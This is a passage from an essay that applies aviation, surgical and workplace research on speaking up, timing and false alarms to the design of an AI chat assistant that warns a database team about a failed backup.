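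Two studies of anaesthetists had different results. Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule to residents, doctors still in specialist training. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that the residents then challenged colleagues better in simulated operations. The gain was smaller than Pian-Smith's team had expected, given that they had told the residents they would have chances to speak up. The study compared the residents with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may have come from a second turn in the simulator.

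In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) ran a stricter test with anaesthetists who had finished their training. They randomly assigned participants to a workshop on speaking up or, according to Mass General Brigham's trial registration, an unrelated lesson on cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The workshop made no significant difference, and only a quarter of the participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist. Established specialists may have firmer habits than residents, but the random assignment alone makes this the more reliable result.

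Practice seems to matter more than explanation. Da Silva, Peisachovich and colleagues (2020), in *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy*, randomly assigned 83 nursing students to one of two ways of preparing for a simulation. One group read a case on paper, along with slides on the two-challenge rule. The other worked through an interactive video of a similar conflict, choosing what to do at several points. Each student then had to give an injection while an actor playing a senior nurse provided wrong information about where to put the needle. In the video group, 36 of 44 students (82 per cent) used the rule correctly, against 15 of 39 (39 per cent) in the paper group. The assessors didn't know which preparation a student had received.

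In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) found that anaesthesia residents who learned specifically how to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general teamwork training.

These gains may not last. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* tested whether adding virtual simulation to classroom teaching would help students at two Canadian colleges speak up, and found no significant effect. In the first simulation, 37 of the 50 students challenged an anaesthetist explicitly and persistently. Of those 37, 25 returned for a second simulation, and nine of them did not do so again. They may have forgotten the training, but the second scenario also involved breaches of sterility that many students may not have noticed. Students at the college where one instructor drilled speaking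 up from the start of the course did much better in the first simulation than those at the other.

Evidence on outcomes is limited. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe one course after which a hospital had markedly fewer near misses and serious events that needed a formal investigation. Care may have become safer, or staff may have reported less, as happened in some of the hospital units Edmondson studied. Across the 14 programmes they reviewed, results were mixed, and few studies used objective measures.

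Reviews of crew resource management training, led by Eduardo Salas in 2001 and Paul O'Connor in 2008, reached a similar conclusion about a wider set of skills. Training generally improved attitudes and behaviour, but the studies could not establish an effect on safety. Helmreich and colleagues had already pointed out that accidents are too rare to show one.

### The failed backup in four steps

In the migration case, an AI assistant could follow PACE exactly. In this invented version, the backup stopped at 02:10 because the disk was full, the last complete copy dates from Monday night, and an engineer called Sam can start a new one.

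As a probe, the assistant would ask the lead, "Are we relying on last night's backup if the migration goes wrong?" A first officer might ask this kind of question even when he knows the answer, so that the captain can discover the problem herself. But the lead might just answer yes. She would then have learned nothing, and the assistant would have withheld the fact she needed.

The alert comes next: "Last night's backup failed at 02:10 because the disk was full. The newest complete copy is from Monday night. If the migration goes wrong, we'll lose everything customers have entered since then." The lead now knows what happened and why it matters, and she can check the log, but the assistant still hasn't suggested what to do.

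The challenge can also ask a specific person to act: "I don't think we should migrate until we have a new backup. Sam, could you start one?" Naming Sam matters more here than it would on a flight deck, where only two people can act when a first officer says "we need to deviate". In a chat with several engineers, each may assume that "we" means somebody else.

The emergency message would be "Stop. Please don't start the migration. We have no backup of anything since Monday night." This makes sense if the lead is about to run the command, but it would be absurd at two in the afternoon.

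Sending these messages one at a time can also be too slow in a chat. Two pilots can get through all four steps in less than a minute, but a lead may read the probe at lunch and not look again until the evening, while the assistant waits for an answer before giving its alert. The assistant should therefore put the alert and the challenge in its first message. It can keep the emergency wording for the last minutes before the migration.

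### Whose face the early steps save

The gentle opening of a script protects the junior team member as well as the superior's dignity. An AI has no career to lose, so it risks nothing by wording a challenge directly, except perhaps a negative rating.

However, a machine can embarrass the lead as easily as a colleague can, perhaps more easily, because its message stays in the chat where everyone can read it. If the assistant is blunt about her rather than about the backup, she may become defensive, and the other engineers may become reluctant to announce their plans.

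A courteous challenge can still be direct. "Last night's backup failed" is as direct as "You didn't check the backup" and fairer to the lead. Fischer and Orasanu's ratings support adding the reason and referring to a shared duty. But some people may find it odd for software to say "we need to", and the pilots rated only wording they believed came from other pilots. "The migration needs a working backup" avoids the question of whether the assistant belongs to the crew.

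An assistant could also message the lead privately, which would give her a chance to correct the plan without an audience, much as a first officer's probe does for a captain. But Sam wouldn't see the message, and neither would anyone who already knows that the backup has been redone. If the lead is in meetings all afternoon, she might not read it until after the migration. A neutral sentence in the group chat seems better here, although a private message might suit a warning about someone's own error.

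Fischer warned that when a captain gives a command without a reason, the first officer may comply without checking whether it is right. A busy team could do the same if an assistant that is usually right said "Postpone the migration". If the assistant had read the wrong server's log, nobody would find out.

### Stating confidence instead of hedging

Chat assistants often soften a correction with phrases such as "you may want to double-check" or "it might be worth confirming". When a person says this, colleagues can also judge her concern from her tone of voice or a worried look, and they learn over time how much she means by "might". In writing, the reader has only the words to go on, and an AI may use them out of habit.

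Suppose an assistant writes "it might be worth checking the backup" whenever it doubts a backup. Sometimes it has seen an error in the log, and the chance that the backup failed is 95 per cent. At other times it has only noticed that a job ran slowly, and the chance is 15 per cent. If the two cases are equally common, a reader who sees the phrase can only infer a 55 per cent chance of failure. She'll worry too much about the slow job and too little about the logged error. The numbers are invented, but any wording that stays the same regardless of the evidence has this effect.

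Removing every hedge would be just as misleading, because the assistant is unsure about some things, and it should say which ones. In the migration case, its first message could read: "Last night's backup failed at 02:10 because the disk was full, and the last complete copy is from Monday night. I'm sure about the log, but I can't see whether anyone has made a copy by hand. If nobody has, I think the migration should wait for a new backup. Sam, could you start one?"

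This message gives the evidence, how sure the assistant is and the action it proposes. It keeps the useful part of advocacy with inquiry, the admission that a colleague may know something more. It doesn't end with the usual chatbot sign-off, "Would you like me to look into this?" That is a permission request, a form that captains rated as ineffective from a first officer, and it lets the lead say "no thanks" without considering the risk.

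A percentage could replace "I'm sure", but a model's stated confidence may be wrong. The time of the failure and the name of the log are more useful, because the lead can check them in a few seconds. If the evidence is weaker, the wording should be more tentative, as in "I can't find an entry for last night's backup, which may mean that it failed or that the log hasn't updated."

A team can write this pattern into the assistant's standing instructions in a few minutes, but should then test whether the assistant follows it, because many of the nursing students who read about the two-challenge rule did not use it. The team can score the results with Fischer and Orasanu's six classes, since two judges working separately put 90 per cent of the pilots' answers in the same class. For example, the team could plant a failed backup, count the assistant's warnings and sort them from hint to command.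 An assistant that hints to the lead but plainly asks a junior engineer to wait is behaving like the first officers in the survey.

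## When to speak: quiet periods, briefings and time-outs

A clear warning does little good if it arrives while the listener is too busy to take it in, or after she has done what it warns against. Aviation and surgical teams set some of the timing in advance, with periods when unnecessary talk must stop and moments when everyone should say what worries them.

### The sterile cockpit

*Cockpit/Cabin Communication* (Chute and Wiener, 1996) describes a Delta Air Lines crash at Dallas/Fort Worth in which the pilots had not set the flaps for take-off. A flight attendant had stood in the cockpit chatting with them for 17 minutes while they taxied and ran their checklists. The NTSB thought the crew might have found the mistake if the captain had ended the conversation.

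Much shorter interruptions can also make people lose their place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had people do the steps of a computer task in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

The chat on the Delta flight was already against the law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had introduced the sterile cockpit rule in 1981, after a series of accidents in which non-essential conversation and activities had distracted crews, according to SKYbrary's *Sterile Flight Deck*. Under the current rule, 14 CFR 121.542 (eCFR, *Flight crewmember duties*), crew members in a critical phase of flight may perform only the duties required for the safe operation of the aircraft. The critical phases are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other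 flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. In these phases an airline may not require its pilots to radio for galley supplies, and a captain may not permit meals, nonessential conversation or nonessential communication with the cabin.

In explaining the rule, the FAA (1981) warned that a trivial task at a busy moment could keep a pilot from doing something essential, such as lowering the landing gear. Some commenters thought the rule too hard to enforce and wanted each airline to decide which activities to ban. The agency disagreed and set one rule for all airlines.

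Quiet is no less useful in automated cockpits. Experts quoted by the business aviation association NBAA (2024) say that monitoring a flight is mainly mental work, which chatter disrupts, and that pilots get distracted more easily when an automated cockpit feels relaxed.

### When a quiet rule stops a warning

The rule bars only nonessential talk, so it allows a warning about a hazard. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of a sterile flight deck explicitly exempts "matters critical to the safe operation of the aircraft". But the person outside the cockpit has to decide whether her news is critical enough to report.

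Chute and Wiener studied accident and incident reports and questionnaires from pilots and flight attendants at two airlines. They found confusion and disagreement about what cabin crew may raise with pilots while the cockpit is sterile. Judging whether something is critical can take technical knowledge that flight attendants don't have. They may not even know whether the rule applies, because the cabin has no altimeter. One airline marked the sterile period with a green light on the cockpit door, which caused confusion. A flight attendant who guesses wrong risks a rebuke from the pilots and disciplinary action by her company. Chute and Wiener concluded that, on balance, these conditions encourage flight attendants to do nothing.

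In one incident report, severe turbulence near Orlando injured several passengers and both flight attendants. The attendants believed the sterile period had begun, so they did not tell the pilots until after landing. If anything else had gone wrong, the pilots would not have known that their cabin crew were hurt. In 1995 a Northwest Airlines flight to Frankfurt landed in Brussels by mistake. The cabin crew had noticed the change of course, and some wondered whether hijackers had taken the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that when the crew realised the aircraft was landing at the wrong airport, the sterile cockpit rule made them reluctant to call the pilots.

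Cabin crew also hesitate to speak up for other reasons. At Dryden, Canada, in March 1989, flight attendant Sonia Hartwick saw wet snow building up on the wings before take-off and did not tell the pilots. They had shown so little interest in her earlier concerns that she felt stupid, and she trusted them to know about the snow. The aircraft crashed and 24 people died. A ban on nonessential talk gives someone in her position another reason not to speak up.

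Incident reports are voluntary, so they can't show how often the rule stops someone from giving a warning. But the reluctance seems to have lasted. AeroSafety World (2012) describes surveys of 263 flight attendants and 264 pilots which suggested that the problems seen at Dryden still impeded communication. Cabin crews also interrupt when they shouldn't. An FAA report summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation listed requests for nonessential information during the sterile period alongside failures to report.

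Chute and Wiener add that airlines lost a go-between when automation eliminated the flight engineer's job. He sat near the door, had lower status than the captain and often looked less busy. A flight attendant could tell him about a problem, and he could pass it on at a suitable moment or go and look for himself.

An AI assistant told to send "only essential messages during an outage" would, like the flight attendant, have to decide what counts as essential, even without her fear of a reprimand. It might not know whether to report a failed backup. The team can reduce the ambiguity by listing examples, such as any risk of losing customer data, though how serious a concern must be is a separate question from when to raise it.

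### Briefings before the work starts

A briefing lets people raise hazards while the plan is still easy to change. Shively and colleagues explain that airline crews name the threats to a flight before it begins and can agree how to avoid them. Typical threats are bad weather and an inexperienced team member. When conditions change in flight, the crew can pause and brief again.

Stating an action aloud before taking it works in the same way. A pilot taxiing at an unfamiliar airport calls out each turn well before reaching it, when a few words are enough to correct a mistake. Correcting it may be much harder once the aircraft has entered the wrong taxiway.

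A briefing also makes it socially easier to speak up. The leader has asked for concerns, so a junior team member isn't interrupting or contradicting anyone in the middle of a task. This works only if the leader opens the conversation. At joint training sessions that Chute and Wiener attended, flight attendants complained almost universally that pilots, especially captains, did not introduce themselves on boarding.

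Briefings can't cover a hazard that appears later, such as the landing gear problem over Portland. In the migration case, the backup failed well before the lead announced in the afternoon what she would do that night. Her announcement is in effect a short briefing, although she didn't intend it as one, and it can cover the failure.

### The surgical time-out

A time-out stops the whole team at a fixed point, whether or not anyone has a concern. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist includes such a pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In the pause before the cut, called the time-out, team members introduce themselves and confirm the patient, the site and the procedure. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses then describe the problems they expect.

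Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before its introduction with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent.

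Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, and almost all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, using data on more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

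Chance can't explain the whole difference. The Ontario data are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw. Patients in Ontario were already less likely to die, so there was less room for improvement. In the high-income hospitals of the earlier study, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant either.

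How the hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered more. Those in the 2009 study had volunteered, had a local team to teach staff how to use it, and knew that researchers were collecting data on them. Ontario's hospitals were following a government mandate. They reported near-perfect compliance, but a hospital can count a checklist as completed even if the surgeon read it aloud to people who were busy with something else. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studies patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. He also thought that three months was too short to change how they worked.

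The 2009 result also has weaknesses. The hospitals all started without the checklist and finished with it, so other improvements over the same period could account for part of the gain. Staff may also have been more careful because someone was watching. A Norwegian trial addressed some of these problems by introducing the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist therefore seems able to reduce complications where staff use it properly, but ordering them to use it does not ensure that they do.

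None of these studies can show how much of the benefit came from people raising concerns. The checklist also reminds staff to give antibiotics on time and to count the sponges, and either could prevent complications without anyone challenging the surgeon.

### Models that speak too early

AI models in a group conversation have to judge for themselves when to speak. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this judgement, named PITCH, from real conversations. In 35 conversations, 89 people chatted in groups of two to four about research topics or plans such as a weekend trip. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a train ticket. For each message, each group member then marked the best turn (one person's contribution to the chat) and the range of acceptable turns, or could say that the message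 should not appear at all.

The people who placed a message all chose the same turn as best for only 30 per cent of the messages, but for 77 per cent at least one turn was acceptable to all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a model's choice as correct if it matched any participant's.

The study tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live version, the conversation appeared one turn at a time, and the model had to decide at each turn whether to send the message. A decision to send was final. In another version the model could see five turns ahead, and in the easiest version it read the whole transcript before choosing. Lay people who had not taken part in the chats also did the live version.

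| | Matched someone's best turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Most of the live errors came from speaking too early. Models placed 46.4 per cent of messages before any participant's acceptable range had begun, and only 1 per cent after every range had ended. On average, they spoke about a quarter of the way through a conversation, whereas participants placed the messages about halfway.

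Part of the trouble is that the participants chose with the whole conversation in front of them, while someone deciding live doesn't know whether a better moment will come. Lay people also placed 39.7 per cent of their messages too early. Their lead over the models deserves some caution because it is small and Wang and colleagues give two different totals for the number of placements behind it, 192 and 331. The best model configuration beat the lay average, with 32.8 per cent of its live choices on someone's best turn.

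A model that decides at every turn whether to speak can also speak too early in most conversations, even if each decision is usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that a message first becomes welcome after 20 turns, and that the model has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each turn before that. The chance that it is still waiting after 20 turns is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so it would speak too early in the other 64 per cent of conversations.

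Another cause may be that the models rarely consider waiting. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to classify the reasons the models wrote for speaking in live runs. In 92.8 per cent of cases the reason was that the message fitted the current topic. The models weighed waiting in only 0.14 per cent of their reasons.

### Models that learn too much silence

Developers can train a model to keep quiet, but they can make it too quiet. Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025), in *DiscussLLM*, used one AI model to generate discussions and trained another to produce a "silent" symbol at every turn where it had nothing useful to add. Training raised the share of those turns at which the model kept quiet from 82 to 97 per cent. But a model that never spoke would score 100 per cent on this measure, so it cannot show whether training made the model too quiet.

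In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) also counted the times when a model should have spoken and didn't. Several models trained on examples from 16,000 synthetic conversations missed, on average, about half of the turns where they should have spoken. Speaking was correct at only about one turn in seven in the training data, so a model that never spoke would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. Nama and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with rewards that treated missed interventions and needless interruptions differently, and the share of missed interventions fell to about 20 per cent.

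AI models wrote all these conversations, and real ones may be harder. Still, the results suggest that language models have no fixed tendency to speak early or stay silent. How readily an assistant speaks depends on how its developer weighs the two errors, and the right balance for a trip-planning chat could be wrong for a team that runs databases.

### Waiting for the group to correct itself

Sometimes an assistant should wait because the group may be about to solve the problem itself. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that joins online meetings about a document it has read. After every turn, the assistant checks for a statement the document contradicts or a question the document could answer. It checks separately for signs that someone has already supplied the correct fact.

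Jarvis keeps a list of open problems and speaks only if it has detected the same one twice without a correction in between. This gives people at least one more turn to correct it themselves. Even then, Jarvis waits until everyone has been silent for about two seconds, and it stops if somebody talks over it for half a second.

In synthetic discussions, Jarvis stayed silent in 97 per cent of the cases where the speakers corrected an error or answered a question themselves. When Oh and colleagues switched off both the waiting and the check for corrections, it stayed silent in only 16 per cent of the cases where speakers corrected their own error. But waiting also led it to miss some errors. Of 720 false statements that nobody corrected, Jarvis missed 166, including 44 where it was waiting to detect the problem a second time.

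The researchers then ran 14 live meetings with 23 participants, in which a team member made deliberate errors. Of 223 errors and open questions, participants resolved 19 before Jarvis acted, Jarvis acted on 155, and 49 went unresolved. People corrected themselves less often than the synthetic test might suggest, although Jarvis may have spoken before some of them had the chance.

In part of each meeting, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and spoke only after someone gave it permission. Ten of the 23 participants preferred this, five preferred that it speak directly, and eight said it depended. Participants also rated the raised hand as less intrusive, but everyone tried it second, so they may have got used to the assistant by then.

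Jarvis waited a median of 6.5 seconds for permission to speak, but one wait in ten lasted more than 50 seconds because people let the current speaker finish. Nine contributions expired after a minute without anyone hearing them. In other cases, somebody else stated the fact while Jarvis was waiting. Such delays do no harm when the fact is a study's sample size, but letting a warning about a hazard expire would be a serious mistake. The raised hand should at least show the topic and the deadline. For example, "I have a concern about tonight's backup, needed before 5:30" lets the group postpone the details without missing the warning.

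### Why an early warning may be right

PITCH and Jarvis deal mainly with useful facts. In PITCH, a message about hotel prices distracts people who are still choosing a city and is useless once they have booked, so participants judged timing by what the group was talking about. A warning about a hazard has to come while somebody can still prevent the harm.

Speaking too early causes about the same brief distraction in both cases, but speaking too late does far more harm when there is a hazard. The lead might prefer to hear about the failed backup in the evening, when she opens her migration plan and is already thinking about it. But a new backup takes hours, and by then she might have no choice but to postpone. A developer who tuned an assistant to match the preferences in PITCH could teach it to delay warnings that should come before anyone is ready to discuss them.

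PITCH's results don't show whether models would also give hazard warnings too early, or whether people would mind. A team that tests its assistant with a planted backup failure could set a repair deadline and score each warning partly by how much time it leaves before the deadline.

### Hold, queue or interrupt

The human practices suggest that an assistant with a warning can hold it and check again later, queue it for the next pause, or interrupt. To choose, it needs to estimate the latest time the warning would still be useful. That is the time of the risky action, minus the time the repair takes, minus the time people need to see the message and respond.

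Suppose the lead announces her plan at 2 p.m. and will start the migration at 10 p.m. Someone needs half an hour to free space on the full disk, the backup takes three hours, and the team usually answers messages within an hour. The latest useful time to mention the full disk is therefore 5:30 p.m.

| Option | Human practice | Use it when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Sterile cockpit | The team is handling something more urgent, or someone already seems to be dealing with the problem, and the latest useful time is still some way off |
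| Queue | Briefing or time-out | A pause will come before the latest useful time |
| Interrupt | The safety exception to the sterile cockpit | No pause will come in time |

At 2 p.m. on an ordinary day, the assistant should send the warning as soon as the lead has posted her plan, because her message invites replies and she may go into a meeting and stop reading. Jarvis's habit of waiting a turn or two makes sense if Sam has just written that he is looking at last night's backup jobs. If nobody has mentioned them, silence in the chat doesn't mean a correction is coming.

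If the team is fighting an outage in the same chat at 2 p.m., the assistant should hold its message until someone writes that the service is back, because the backup is unrelated to the outage and three and a half hours remain. If the outage is still going at 5:30, the assistant should interrupt, preferably by notifying an engineer who isn't working on it. That person can then do the job that flight engineers did for cabin crew.

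An assistant that decides to hold a message must set a timer for the latest time the message would still be useful. Jarvis counts turns instead, which works in a meeting where somebody is always talking. In a chat, the lead's post may be the last message of the afternoon, and the software may never run the model again. Without a timer, the assistant would then stay silent, as cabin crews did because of the sterile cockpit rule.

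A spoken remark interrupts everyone who hears it, but people can ignore a chat message until they finish what they are doing. Chat messages distract people mostly through notifications, so the assistant can post a warning without one for people to read later, or interrupt by alerting one named person.

At 9:55 p.m. it is too late for a new backup, but postponing the migration takes seconds. The assistant should alert the lead immediately, because she can only postpone the migration before she runs her first command. At 10:10 the choice is harder. She is working through steps in a fixed order, an interruption could make her skip one, and a half-finished migration may be worse than a finished one. The assistant can wait until she reports the end of a step if the remaining steps only copy data, but it should interrupt at once if the next step deletes the old records.

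The team can avoid these late decisions by scheduling its own time-out. The lead could post a short notice before she starts, and again in the afternoon when there is time for a new backup. Each notice would prompt the assistant to look for problems and report what it found. Ontario's experience is a reason to ask for specifics. People will soon stop reading "No concerns", but they can react to "Last complete backup: Monday, 11:40 p.m."

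A short script that blocks the migration unless there is a recent backup would do this fixed check more reliably than an AI, because it can't misjudge when to intervene. An assistant is more useful for hazards that nobody thought to put in a script. For example, a colleague may have mentioned that morning that she would be using the old database for a customer demonstration that night.

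## What is worth raising: warnings, suggestions and false alarms

An assistant that reads a team's messages and logs will find something to mention almost every hour. On the afternoon of the migration, it might notice not only the failed backup but also that the lead has miscounted the database tables, that a colleague's query runs slowly and that a different order of steps would finish sooner. If it posts all of this, the warning about the backup will be only one of four messages. Research on employees offers a way to sort such messages by whether they warn of harm or propose an improvement.

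### Two kinds of voice

Liang, Farh and Farh (2012), in *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, divided employee voice into two kinds. Prohibitive voice is expressing concern about practices, incidents or behaviour that harm the organisation. Promotive voice is offering new ideas or suggestions for making it work better. Both are well meant and challenge the way things are done.

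*Psychometric Validation of the Dutch Version of the Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (Sijbom and Koen, 2021) tested a translation of the same questionnaire with 121 employees of consultancy firms. One statement for promotive voice is about proactively making suggestions on issues that may affect the unit, and one for prohibitive voice is about advising colleagues against behaviour that would hamper job performance. The two scores correlated at 0.48, so people who do more of one tend to do more of the other, but plenty of people favour one kind.

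Liang and colleagues surveyed 239 employees in China and their supervisors in two waves, and the supervisors reported how much each employee spoke up. The researchers tested which of three conditions led to which kind of voice. The conditions were psychological safety, felt obligation for constructive change (a sense of duty to correct problems and improve how things work) and organisation-based self-esteem (the belief that one is a capable and valued member of the workplace).

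In one study, psychological safety had the strongest relationship with later warnings (prohibitive voice), and felt obligation with later suggestions (promotive voice). Self-esteem had the weakest effect. Psychological safety also increased both kinds of voice more among employees who felt a strong obligation. A summary of the study by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2013) explains why a warning takes more safety than a suggestion. Listeners readily see the good intention behind an idea, but pointing out a problem can make them defensive and look like complaining.

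Supervisors could report speaking up only when they noticed it, and they may have remembered complaints about themselves better than other complaints. HKUST adds that the emphasis on harmony in Chinese workplaces may have strengthened the effect of psychological safety.

*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) combined the results of many earlier studies. Over a third of the conditions it examined, including psychological safety, had significantly different associations with the two kinds of voice. Newton (2018), in *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice*, writes that safety was more closely associated with promotive voice, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found in their study of 239 people. One study can easily differ from an average over many workplaces, so fear may not suppress warnings more than ideas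 everywhere.

### How supervisors rate the speaker

Chamberlin and colleagues also found that job performance was positively associated with promotive voice and negatively associated with prohibitive voice. This does not show that people who give warnings do worse work. Newton points out that the leaders who hear employees' concerns commonly rate their performance too, so some may mark down the person who brings bad news. Weak performers may also complain more, or badly run departments may produce both more problems and lower ratings.

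The reaction to a suggestion can affect more than the two people involved. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what happens after someone speaks up, gives the example of a manager who feels threatened and rejects a suggestion, which then lowers the speaker's status among co-workers.

If users react to an AI assistant as supervisors seem to react to employees, training it on user ratings will produce more suggestions and fewer warnings, which is the opposite of what a team that runs databases needs.

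### Warnings pushed, suggestions held

A simple policy for an AI teammate would be to post warnings unasked and hold suggestions until someone invites them. A good reason for this is that the lead can ask for ideas whenever she wants them, but she can't ask about a failed backup if she doesn't suspect it failed. Warnings also tend to lose their value with delay, while most suggestions will be as good next week.

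Suggestions are also harder to limit than warnings. A language model can think of ten reasonable-sounding improvements to any plan at any time, so a team that lets in every suggestion has no limit on how many it will get. Reports of failed backups are limited by the number of backups that failed, provided that the model checks the log and doesn't make them up.

The policy fails in edge cases, though. If the lead writes that the database has 41 tables and it has 42, a correction is prohibitive voice, since it points out something wrong, but it is useless if nothing depends on the number. Now suppose the lead's plan contains no mistake, but the assistant knows that she could rehearse the whole migration on a copy of the database first. Suggesting this is promotive voice, a new idea for doing the job better, and if the assistant waits until someone asks, the team could lose its data.

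Warnings and suggestions can also be hard to tell apart. "There is no way to undo this step" is a warning and "you could take a snapshot before this step" is a suggestion, but the lead learns the same thing from both. An assistant that had to hold suggestions could get around the policy by rephrasing them as warnings.

In these cases, useful messages differ from useless ones in how much could go wrong and whether anyone could put it right. A policy on speaking up therefore needs to consider stakes and reversibility as well as the kind of voice, such as a warning or a suggestion.

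| | Little at stake, or easy to undo | Much at stake and hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The database has 42 tables, not 41. | Last night's backup failed. |
| Suggestion | A shorter name for the new column would be clearer. | You could rehearse the migration on a copy. |

The assistant should raise both messages in the right-hand column unasked and hold both in the left-hand one.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade tasks in 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in April and May 2026. The model sorted the tasks into four tiers based on whether the result could be undone, who outside would see it and how much damage an error could do. Of the conversations it could grade, 20 per cent were ephemeral (private and fully reversible), 24 per cent operational, 44 per cent consequential and 12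 per cent high-stakes (irreversible or with major public, financial or legal impact).

The grading depends on the model's judgement. Shao and colleagues refined their instructions until the model agreed with human labels on ten sample conversations per question, which is a small test. The conversations were also one-to-one, and the user had brought the task to the AI. Still, the same three questions work for something the AI noticed by itself. In the case of the failed backup, nobody can recover the lost records, customers will notice, and the damage could be large.

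### When a message is worth the interruption

The same considerations fit into a rule. The assistant should speak when

p × L × h > c

where p is the probability that it is right, L is the loss that the team would avoid by acting on the message, h is the chance that someone will heed it, and c is the cost of interrupting. The formula resembles the one for a nervous crew member, except that c is the cost to the people who have to read the message, not to the speaker. If the developer leaves c out, every true remark is worth making.

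In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued that software acting on its own initiative should take account of its confidence, the user's goals and the harm an error could do. Shively and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the cockpit. Automation that continuously recalculates the best route could propose a change every time the wind shifts slightly. They therefore suggest a working agreement, which sets out in advance who does what under which conditions. Under such an agreement, the automation would propose a new route only if the difference in risk or cost passed a set threshold.

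Suppose a migration without a recent backup has a 3 per cent chance of going wrong, which would lose the team 200 hours of work. The expected loss is 6 hours. If five people each spend three minutes on a message, c is 15 minutes. The table uses invented values for the rest.

| Message | p | L | h | p × L × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last night's backup failed. | 0.9 | 6 hours | 0.7 | 3.8 hours |
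| You could rehearse on a copy. | 0.5 | 6 hours | 0.5 | 1.5 hours |
| There are 42 tables, not 41. | 0.99 | 1 minute | 0.9 | under 1 minute |

The backup and the rehearsal are both well worth mentioning, even if the rehearsal takes an hour. The assistant should not mention the number of tables, although that is the point it is most sure about.

In practice, nobody knows L this precisely. A team can use tiers like those of Shao and colleagues instead of hours, and an assistant can usually tell that a lost customer record is more serious than a miscounted table. L is also smaller if somebody else is about to say the same thing, so the meeting assistant Jarvis waits to see whether people correct themselves.

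A more serious problem is that the rule allows too many false alarms. Under the rule, the assistant in the backup example would still speak if p fell to 0.06, because 0.06 × 6 hours × 0.7 is about 15 minutes. It would then be wrong about sixteen times for every time it was right. Each message would be justified on its own, but the team would soon stop reading them, and h would fall below 0.7.

### Two errors in two hundred statements

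Even an accurate checker can be wrong most of the times it objects, because most of what people say is correct. If a team makes 200 factual statements in a week and two are wrong, an assistant that catches 90 per cent of errors will make 1.8 justified interjections on average. If it also objects to 5 per cent of the 198 correct statements, it will make 9.9 unjustified ones, so only about 15 per cent of its interjections will be correct.

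| False-alarm rate | True interjections | False interjections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |

Suppose 1 per cent of the items an assistant checks contain errors, and it raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest. Even if it caught every error, only 17 per cent of its warnings would be right, so better detection alone would barely help. Missing some errors is worthwhile if it reduces false alarms. An assistant that caught only 60 per cent of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, would be right in 55 per cent of its warnings.

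An assistant can lower its false alarm rate by checking each warning before posting it. If the check rejects nine out of ten false alarms and keeps the true ones, a rate of 5 per cent falls to 0.5 per cent. The check has to use new evidence, such as the backup file itself, because a model that only rereads its own reasoning may repeat the mistake.

Another way to make more of the assistant's warnings correct is to have it check fewer things. Suppose it checks only plans that change the live database, and one in five of these has a serious flaw. Among 200 such plans, the assistant with the 5 per cent false alarm rate would catch 36 of the 40 flaws and raise 8 false alarms, so 82 per cent of its warnings would be correct. It is no better at spotting flaws than before, but flaws are more common in the plans it checks, which is another reason for it not to check table counts.

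### Alarm fatigue

When most warnings are false or unimportant, hospital staff respond more slowly to them or stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. They checked 12,671 of the alarms that signalled irregular heart rhythms and found that about 89 per cent were false.

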